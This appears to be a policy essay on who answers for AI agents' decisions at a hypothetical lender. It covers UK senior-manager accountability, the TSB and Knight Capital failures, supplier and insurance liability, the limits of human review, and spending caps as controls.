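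A law passed in 2013 would have required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament repealed that requirement before it took effect. The regulator now has to prove that they failed to do so. A head of credit who has no record of which tests they saw, or why they accepted them, would still find it hard to answer the regulator's case.

Regulators can also enforce the conduct rules directly, and have done so against executives who did not take reasonable steps to make their area comply. Penalties include fines, public censure and bans from the industry. The regime does not require senior managers to compensate customers, so it supplements the company's liability.

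### TSB's failed migration

No British regulator appears to have penalised a senior manager over an AI agent. The closest precedent is the case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB when the bank, which had 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system in April 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, fined him five years later. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the case in unusual detail.

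TSB rented its computer system from Lloyds, its former owner. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, it planned to move TSB to a new platform that its technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would build and run. SABIS relied on its own suppliers for much of the work. Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

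TSB moved some services early, and these had problems, but Abarca did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, some suppliers had not yet given SABIS their confirmations, and others had given theirs with caveats. Abarca then assured colleagues, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was ready and that they could rely on its confirmation. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

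The migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved across successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and that TSB paid £32.7 million in redress and £48.65 million in fines.

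The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. It relied on a conduct rule, not on the duty of responsibility, but the dispute was again about reasonable steps. In its announcement, the Bank of England faulted him for not adequately considering whether to investigate further before assuring the board that SABIS was ready. Much of the letter he relied on described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to do, and he had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' claims. The PRA also said it was not enough that the suppliers' contracts complied with its outsourcing rules.

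A head of credit could easily make a similar mistake with an AI agent. Suppose a supplier writes that the new version of its model is as accurate as the old one. To follow the TSB precedent, the head of credit would need to find out what the supplier had tested, try the new version on the lender's own past applications, including those from self-employed people, and tell the board about any unfinished checks. If an earlier version had caused problems, the head of credit would also need to reassess the supplier. Abarca was preparing for one large launch, but a supplier may change an agent's model several times a year, and each change could require repeating much of this work.

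Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. TSB had named an owner for the risk that materialised, which made it easier to hold someone to account but did not prevent the failure.

### What British regulators have clarified

Firms broadly support the Senior Managers Regime. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and found no firm arguing that the regime's model of accountability should change. Firms wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, which they said would give them more confidence to use autonomous AI.

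Mills agreed that the regime still applied, but thought that at the observer level firms would struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Opaque models and drift could make this so much worse that a regulator could not tell who had really been responsible, or a named executive could not have controlled the outcome. Mills thought better testing tools might help, and that future models might be less opaque. The review recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they took reasonable steps, but did not say which steps would be enough for a particular agent.

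Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for guidance, including on how much assurance senior managers should seek about AI. The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and stresses that they create no new requirements. The case studies cover governance, resilience and consumer outcomes, including the treatment of vulnerable customers.

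Some firms had put AI tools into use before deciding who was in charge of them, according to the National Law Review, so staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision when risks appeared. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, so their records were incomplete, which would make it harder for a senior manager to show later what they had done. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, and that one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch.

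Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA also hopes to see boards set the AI strategy and risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk they accept) and receive regular information about results. Senior managers should be responsible for AI risks in their areas from the design stage. They don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge the people who are. The head of credit, for example, would need to know which applicants the agent tends to misjudge and how the lender would detect those errors, but not how a language model works.

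Adding a human reviewer does not settle who answers for an agent's decision. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that the FCA warned firms against relying too much on manual review and gaining false comfort from it. The FCA also encouraged firms to keep inventories of their agents. This kind of inventory, or agent register, lists each agent's owner, powers, limits and risk level, and would at least show which agents have no owner. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, so someone at each firm will have to recognise near misses when they happen.

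Regulators have not created a new senior manager role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, whose holder is normally responsible for technology. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* argues instead that nearly all senior managers will have some responsibility for overseeing AI, and that their statements of responsibilities should make this explicit. Grant Thornton's approach better suits an agent that makes business decisions. At the hypothetical lender, the chief operations officer could keep the credit agent running perfectly while it refused the wrong people, and only the head of credit would be in a position to notice.

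People disagree about how much all this helps. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. The trade body TheCityUK reported in *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* that some members wanted worked examples of how the regime applies, particularly where unregulated technology companies are involved, while others wanted any further clarification to address clearly defined problems backed by evidence. The 20 case studies give a head of credit a reasonable idea of what poor practice looks like, but they don't specify how many tests are enough or how quickly an agent's owner should notice a fault, and firms may not find out until the FCA brings a case.

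### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers companies in any industry. It advises them to set limits before launch on what an agent can do and to make people meaningfully accountable for it, but it spreads the work more widely than the British regime does. Inside the company, it assigns separate duties to the leaders who decide what an agent is for, the team that builds it, the security team and the staff who use it. It also advises companies to specify in contracts what model developers and other suppliers must do.

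This division is realistic, because a fault in an agent can begin with any of these people. But a company could follow the advice and still have nobody who answers for the result as a whole. Singapore's financial regulator partly fills that gap with separate guidelines under which banks and insurers should identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is closer to Britain's. It has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms must register accountable executives, including one for information technology, and those executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws. Under the statute, reasonable steps include proper governance and risk controls, ways of finding and fixing problems, and safeguards against inappropriate delegation. A lender that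 let an agent approve large loans without first testing it would struggle to show that it had such safeguards against inappropriate delegation.

Australia also lets several executives share a responsibility and holds them jointly accountable for it. The penalties differ from Britain's. Regulators can disqualify an executive who breaches these duties but can't fine them for the breach alone. An executive who was personally involved in the firm's own violation can be fined. The firm must hold back at least 40% of the executive's bonus, usually for four years, and cut it if the executive breaches the duties. This delay may suit AI agents well, because a fault such as the one affecting self-employed applicants can take months to show up in complaints.

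### Why name one person

Suppose the lender has not named an owner for its credit agent. The credit team assumes the technology team is watching the model, while the technology team assumes the credit team is responsible for lending results. When complaints from self-employed applicants start to rise, each team can reasonably wait for the other to act, and meanwhile the agent keeps making the same mistake.

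Naming the head of credit as the agent's owner should make it easier to stop the agent, because nobody has to establish first whose job that is. An owner who may have to answer for the agent personally also has a reason to learn how it fails before a regulator asks. And customers, colleagues and the board know who must explain its decisions. These benefits depend on the owner having real authority over the agent, including the power to switch it off without the sales director's permission.

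The TSB case gives this argument some support, even though the migration ended badly. The bank originally planned to migrate in November 2017, and the PRA credits Abarca with a leading part in postponing it. An owner with enough standing can therefore delay a risky launch, at least once.

The main alternative to holding executives personally accountable is to hold only the company liable. This is simpler, since the company has the money and nobody needs to work out which executive was at fault. It also avoids scapegoating one person for a decision that many people shaped. But shareholders bear the fine, and the executives who took the risk may already have collected their bonuses. Mills sees personal accountability as a possible check on firms that put growth above everything else and treat fines as a business expense.

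Executives who fear personal liability may avoid useful agents or spend their time collecting documents to protect themselves. Some firms told Mills they wanted clearer guidance before using autonomous AI, which is a mild form of this problem. This is more a reason to tell executives what counts as reasonable steps than to remove their liability.

Sharing responsibility seems fairer when several people control different parts of an agent, and the British regime allows it. TSB had divided responsibility for its outsourcing rules between Abarca and another senior manager. The split did not protect Abarca, because his share clearly included the relationship with SABIS. Sharing can work if each person's part is that specific. At the lender, the operations chief could answer for the agent's security and reliability, and the head of compliance for checking it against lending law. The head of credit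 should still answer for the loans the agent makes and refuses, and should have the power to stop it.

There is a strong case for organising a company so that one named owner answers for an agent's decisions, although critics doubt that anyone can really control an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day. Naming an owner does less to help compensate customers, because the money still has to come from the company.

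### What a supplier can take on

Outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that firms in the 2026 survey rated highly material. A lender that buys its credit agent can use the contract to make the supplier pay for some of the agent's mistakes. But an applicant whom the agent refused has not signed that contract and can still claim against the lender.

The usual tool is an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover certain losses. Suppliers normally limit how much they will pay, often to about a year's fees. If the lender pays £300,000 a year for the agent and the self-employed fault costs £630,000, an indemnity with that limit leaves the lender to cover at least £330,000 itself. The supplier may also argue that the lender caused the fault by giving the agent poor instructions or bad data. And if the same fault affects 50 lenders, the supplier may not have enough money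 to pay them all.

Some losses are hard to pass on to others. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal refused to let Safeway, a supermarket chain, recover a competition penalty from its former directors and employees, because the law had imposed the penalty on the company for its own wrongdoing. A lender that tried to recover an FCA fine from a supplier might meet the same objection, even if the supplier had agreed to indemnify it.

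Contract terms that give the lender information may be worth more than the indemnity. The FCA suggests that firms negotiate advance notice of model updates, according to Mondaq. Access to logs, permission to test the agent independently and help moving to another supplier would also be useful. These rights let the named owner find faults sooner and more easily show that they took reasonable steps, but only if the owner uses them. The National Law Review reports that some firms accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, and that one firm had to redesign its product because its underlying model was retired.

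Suppliers may also be directly liable to the people their software affects. Derek Mobley, an American jobseeker, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was not the employer.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let much of the case against Workday continue. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, which here means people or companies acting on its behalf. Lin held that Workday could be one because the complaint plausibly alleged that employers had delegated part of their traditional hiring work to it, deciding whom to reject. Selling employers a spreadsheet would not make a company their agent. In May 2025 Lin allowed other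 applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

The legal agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is the company Workday, and its software has no separate liability. The ruling does not excuse the employers either, because a principal usually remains liable for what its agent does. If other courts follow the ruling, a person harmed by a system bought from a vendor will be able to sue the vendor as well as the company that used it. A rejected borrower would have to argue the vendor's liability again under lending law, which has different definitions.

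The EU's new product liability directive will help only some of the people harmed by an agent's decision. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes suppliers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But it covers only injury, damage to property and lost data, so a person whom an agent wrongly refused a loan could not use it to recover a purely financial loss.

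### What insurance covers

An insurer might pay when the supplier can't or won't, depending largely on the kind of policy. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in a company's services, directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against the people who run it, and cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and data breaches. The FCA recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, but a typical cyber policy might pay nothing if an agent misreads applicants' income and no hacker was involved.

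Many older policies do not mention AI, so insurers and customers are left to argue about whether ordinary wording covers an agent's mistakes. Some insurers have begun to exclude such mistakes explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These mainly concern injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so they matter less to a lender than to a manufacturer or publisher. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' and officers' policies, covering almost any claim that arises from the use of AI. A board with that wording in its policy could have no cover for a claim that it had failed to oversee an agent.

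Not all insurers use exclusions. AIG, another large insurer, obtained the option to use them but said in late 2025 that it had no plans to do so. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London have backed a policy from a company called Armilla that pays when an AI tool performs significantly worse than it did at the start, for instance if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. That would help with drift, but it might not help with the self-employed fault, because that fault was there from the first day.

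Insurance also doesn't cover the penalties that are supposed to change executives' behaviour. The FCA bans firms from insuring against its fines, and from paying a fine on behalf of an employee or director. A policy can cover a head of credit's legal fees, but the head of credit has to pay the fine.

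## Whether one person can answer for thousands of machine decisions

If the head of credit is named as the owner of the lender's credit agent, everyone knows whom to ask when it goes wrong, but that doesn't mean the head of credit deserves the blame. The agent decides 3,000 applications a day, and its owner will never see most of them. Critics have argued for more than twenty years that nobody can fairly answer for a machine like this, and experiments suggest that having people check such decisions helps less than one would hope.

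### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. For most machines, the operating manual determines who had control. The operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

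A machine that keeps learning after installation does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagined a lift in a tall office building that adapts to passenger traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. Such a machine also learns partly by making mistakes, so its designer has to allow them. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to deserve blame for them.

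Matthias rejected the remedy of having an expert check everything a machine does, arguing in a footnote that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Supervision also fails when the machine works too fast to follow or has more information than its supervisor.

Even if the lender's agent doesn't learn on the job as the lift does, drift creates a similar problem, because the agent that the head of credit tested in March may behave differently in June. Matthias treats legal liability and moral responsibility together, but the argument is weaker on liability, because a lender can be liable for an agent's mistake even if nobody there could have predicted it. That leaves open whether any individual should answer for the mistake. Matthias seems to worry more about companies than about individuals, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap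 means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would fairly take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working alongside an automated system can be unfairly blamed for its failure. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that when the person absorbs the blame, this protects the system at the person's expense.

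One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Newspapers and a presidential commission stressed human error, and the operators did shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

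An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software did not recognise her as a person, and the company had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

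People do not always blame the nearest human. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had worked on the fault for months before the story came out. Elish thinks crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident, when someone was close enough to look as if they could have prevented it.

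At the lender, that description fits a reviewer who clicked "approve" on the self-employed plumber's refusal better than it fits the head of credit, who helped choose the agent and could have objected. It also fits a junior product manager whom the lender names as owner because nobody senior wants the job. Elish's argument is therefore mainly a reason not to name the wrong person. An executive named as owner can still end up in the same position if, for instance, the chief executive insisted on the launch and the owner had no real power to refuse. But Elish is writing about public blame, whereas a regulator must at least prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps.

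### The cost of approving every decision

Some guidance still assumes that a person can approve each decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching supervision to risk, gives a loan officer the final say on every loan that an AI system recommends or rejects. The number of loan officers the lender would need depends on how long each one spends on a file. The table assumes a 7.5-hour working day.

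| Time per file | Hours a day for 3,000 files | Reviewers on duty | Files per reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 50 | 7 | 450 |
| 6 minutes | 300 | 40 | 75 |
| 15 minutes (an underwriter deciding alone) | 750 | 100 | 30 |

Six minutes is enough to read a summary and look at a bank statement or two, but probably not to notice that the agent has misunderstood one. Since the agent works every day and people work five days a week, having 40 reviewers on duty means employing 56, before allowing for holidays and sickness. At £50,000 each, they would cost £2.8 million a year, more than nine times the £300,000 the supplier charges for the agent.

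This is a lot of work, but 60% less than having underwriters decide everything. A cautious lender could manage it for credit decisions. Extending it to quotes and routing would take 2,000 hours a day, or 267 reviewers, many of whom would be approving which call-centre queue a customer should join. The lender would be under constant pressure to cut the time per file, and an approval given in one minute would mean very little.

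Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has doubts about keeping a human in the loop in markets where even a one-minute delay is too long. Her June 2026 speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal dealt with agents that trade securities or make payments for customers. She said that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) treated the speech as a potential change of policy, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

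Breeden rejected requiring human approval for every action an agent takes, which leaves room for requiring it for some. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view from a group of financial and technology firms that she co-chairs. Members said that firms widely rely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected data to see how a system responds.

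Reviewing only some decisions takes fewer reviewers, but somebody has to choose which decisions to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the lender, that would mean 1,176 files a day and about 16 reviewers, or 888 files and about 12 reviewers, though a lender would need far better than 76% reliability. One system's errors were probably easier to pick out in advance, so a lender comparing two agents should ask about that as well as accuracy.

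*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which studied AI in public services, also argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent those reviewers are. If the lender's agent sends people only low-confidence files, and it misreads self-employed income with high confidence, no reviewer will see the problem.

### What happens when people check machines

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that human review works even when there is time for it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies. The evidence suggested that people could not do the checking the policies required. The promise of human review also made it easier to adopt bad algorithms and then blame frontline staff for the results.

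The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a small loan to repay.

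About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow its advice as those who saw the fair system's recommendations.

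The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They had made only twelve quick choices for a few euros, which differs from a day's work in a credit department. Still, they were professionals who had received an explicit warning, and many reviewers don't get one.

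People also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

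The effect can be much smaller. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking debt claims in which a court may rule against a borrower who has not responded. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did slightly worse than people who worked without it. Practice may not solve the problem. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

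Other results are more encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment in which people with an algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions than people without it, though the algorithm alone did better than either group. The review also describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A lender shouldn't assume that any 40 underwriters can do this, but it could try to find those who can and give them the difficult files.

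Researchers know less about what happens as the volume rises. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and how reviewers may eventually lose the skills the job requires. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an experiment showing how a reviewer's approval rate changes when the load rises from, say, 30 files a day to 450.

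Better agents may make the reviewer's job harder. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that companies use AI systems only for tasks the systems already do well. The remaining errors are therefore difficult to find. If the lender's agent were wrong once in 1,000 files, a reviewer who read 75 a day would come across an error about once every 13 working days, and few people can stay alert for errors that rare.

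A lender that uses reviewers should measure whether they help. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at how often reviewers reject or correct the AI's output, why, and how long they take. A high correction rate doesn't prove good supervision, since reviewers may be adding their own bias, so somebody also has to read a selection of the cases. A more direct test would be to put files with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Green wants government agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit it to public review. A company's board could ask for the same evidence before approving an agent.

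### Answering for the system

Managers have always answered for decisions they did not see. They do so by taking responsibility for whom they hire, what limits they set and how they check the work. Even when the lender had 100 underwriters, the head of credit did not read 3,000 files a day. The owner of an AI agent can similarly answer for its purpose, the limits on what it may do, the tests it passed and the decision to keep it running or stop it.

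Matthias left room for this reply by noting in another footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning about its dangers. Matthias set this aside as a different point, but for a company it is probably the main one. Somebody at the lender decides to let an imperfect agent read bank statements, even though nobody there controls how it reads a particular one.

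The comparison with human staff has a weakness, however, because the threat of discipline restrains underwriters but not an agent. The head of credit used to share accountability with 100 underwriters and can no longer do so. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that companies must therefore build accountability into how they deploy an agent, through preventive controls and good records, or it will come only after something has gone wrong. The process that proposes an action should also not be the only one that approves and audits it.

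Philosophers have tried to define control for cases where nobody approves each action. In 2018, when much of the debate concerned autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them as tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing, which requires that the behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

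The lender's reason for refusing a loan should be that the applicant probably can't repay it. An agent that refuses the plumber because it misreads irregular income isn't responding to that reason, so it fails the tracking condition, even if a tired reviewer approved the refusal. The tracing condition fails if nobody at the lender understood that the agent might misread irregular income, or if the person who understood had no say in how the lender used it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each loan, but listing someone's name in a register isn't enough to meet them.

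*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to organisations. It proposes that a named person answer for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. Under this approach, the head of credit would sign one recorded decision to let the agent lend within the policy, and that decision would cover thousands of loans. If the loans went badly, reviewers would check whether the head of credit had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered any warnings in writing. A head of credit who had done all this could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

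### What an owner needs

Holding the owner responsible for an agent's decisions is fair only if the owner can influence the agent. At a minimum, the head of credit needs the power to refuse a launch, narrow what the agent may do, reject a supplier's update and switch the agent off. EDPS gives the example of an external advisory group to England's exams regulator that lacked such power. In 2020 the regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the group could not change how the algorithm was used.

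The power to stop an agent can also weaken over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop as unproven if nobody has used or tested it. If the head of credit switches the agent off, about 125 applications an hour must be handled another way. A lender that has kept ten underwriters can decide 300 a day, so nine out of ten applicants will have to wait. An owner who knows this may hesitate to stop the agent on suspicion alone, and will almost certainly hesitate if the lender has kept no underwriters.

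A bonus that depends on how much the agent saves gives its owner, the head of credit, a financial reason to leave it on. If the chief executive overrules the owner's objection, the record should show this, so that the chief executive answers for the decision.

An owner can learn something about which applicants the agent misjudges by reading a sample of its files. If 15% of applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 20 files has a 96% chance of including at least one self-employed applicant and takes two hours to read. The owner might still miss the fault in a single file, so they also need someone independent of the supplier to prepare figures comparing self-employed applicants with everyone else.

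All of this takes time, which limits how many agents one person can own. An owner who gives each agent half a day a week can look after ten and do nothing else. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. They describe companies with thousands of agents, many made by staff with no technical training, and specialists who feared that some agents had no clear owner to switch them off. Elsayed and Jones work for a company that sells AI governance software, which gives them a reason to emphasise the problem. But even if a company named an owner for every agent, by dividing 2,000 agents among 20 executives, each executive would have 100, ten times as many as one person could look after at half a day each.

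The owner also needs a budget for testing, reviewers who can handle difficult files, and enough underwriters to make stopping the agent possible. A lender that has replaced 100 underwriters can afford to keep ten. If the lender refuses to provide this budget, the head of credit would be wise to decline the role, or at least object in writing.

### Where an owner still cannot answer

Even a well-equipped owner can test an agent properly and still be wrong about how it will perform. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop. The shop lost money at first. Months later, with newer models and better tools, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the offices of the Wall Street Journal. An owner who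 had relied on the second trial would have had good evidence and still been surprised. Models have improved since 2025, but an owner would still face some uncertainty in each new setting, and starting with a few customers there would reduce the damage if the agent did badly.

The supplier may also know things the owner does not. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a problem of "many hands", in which one company builds the model, another turns it into a product and a third uses it. They argue that agents widen the differences in what each company knows. The head of credit can fairly answer for choosing a supplier that shares little information, but not for a fault the supplier discovered and hid.

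If a refused applicant asks why the lender said no, the head of credit can truthfully reply that the agent is right about most applicants, but that does not answer the question. Matthias argued similarly that statistics about the overall performance of lifts do not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. So somebody has to be able to reopen the file, work out what happened and change the decision. This takes much less work than approving everything in advance. If 1% of the day's applicants asked for a review, there would be 30 files to reopen, a day's work for one underwriter.

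The lender could not assume that the agent had treated the other 99% correctly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may not object because they don't know how to or fear it will count against them. Most self-employed applicants the agent wrongly refuses would probably apply elsewhere rather than complain. A right to complain therefore can't replace the owner's checks.

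Some harm will remain that a careful owner could not reasonably have foreseen. In those cases Matthias is right that no individual deserves the blame, although the lender can still compensate the customer. People already treat many accidents this way, and it seems tolerable if it is rare. But the owner can claim not to have foreseen each kind of fault only once. Once the lender discovers that its agent misreads self-employed income, letting the agent keep deciding those applications is a choice, and the head of credit can answer for it.

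## Controls that act before a decision takes effect

A named owner can stop a fault only after someone finds it, and until then an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day keeps repeating it.

### What a delay costs

The amount a company loses depends on four numbers:

loss = decisions per day × share faulty × loss per fault × days until stopped

Suppose the hypothetical lender's pricing agent wrongly gives 2% of customers a discount, and each mistake costs £40 in lost interest. At 12,000 quotes a day, that makes 240 faulty quotes and, if every customer accepts, a loss of £9,600 a day. If the lender reviews its pricing every 90 days and the fault starts just after a review, the lender loses £864,000 before it finds out.

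Now suppose the lender's pricing software reduces any discount above £5 to £5 before the customer sees the quote. The agent makes the same 240 mistakes, but they cost £1,200 a day, and the cap works even if nobody knows about the fault.

| Time until the lender stops the fault | Loss without a cap | Loss with a £5 cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | £864,000 | £108,000 |
| 7 days | £67,200 | £8,400 |
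| 1 hour | £400 | £50 |

To match the cap's 90-day result through detection alone, the lender would have to find and stop the fault in a little over 11 days. Other controls change the formula's other numbers. Testing before launch should lower the share of faulty decisions, and an hourly limit on the quotes the agent can send lowers the number of decisions.

An hour's delay costs little here, but the lender may not detect a fault that quickly. A mistaken discount looks just like a correct one, so the lender may need weeks of figures to notice the problem. Some automated systems can also do enormous damage in much less than an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explained a new rule for American brokers, includes a similar calculation. A malfunctioning algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each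 for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if its owner took two minutes to notice.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later a similar failure happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the failure in detail.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped trading when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight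 servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

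Knight had several chances to detect the problem. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and no automatic control stopped the orders when the account exceeded it.

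The technology team then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and this activated Power Peg on them too. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

According to the SEC, a check by a second technician could have prevented the incident. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Even a crude comparison would have caught the fault, because ordinary order-splitting does not turn 212 orders into millions.

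Knight's failure is relevant to the lender because Knight's monitoring showed people that there was a problem, but they could not work out the cause quickly enough and had no instruction to stop the system before finding it. The lender's risk is different in other ways. Knight's router was conventional software with an installation error, not AI. The lender's agents are also far slower, and a bad hour of pricing costs £400.

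### The rule Knight had already broken

The SEC's market access rule, which it explained in 2010, had applied to Knight since July 2011. Previously, some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any check by the broker, an arrangement traders called "naked" access. The SEC considered checks made only after a trade inadequate.

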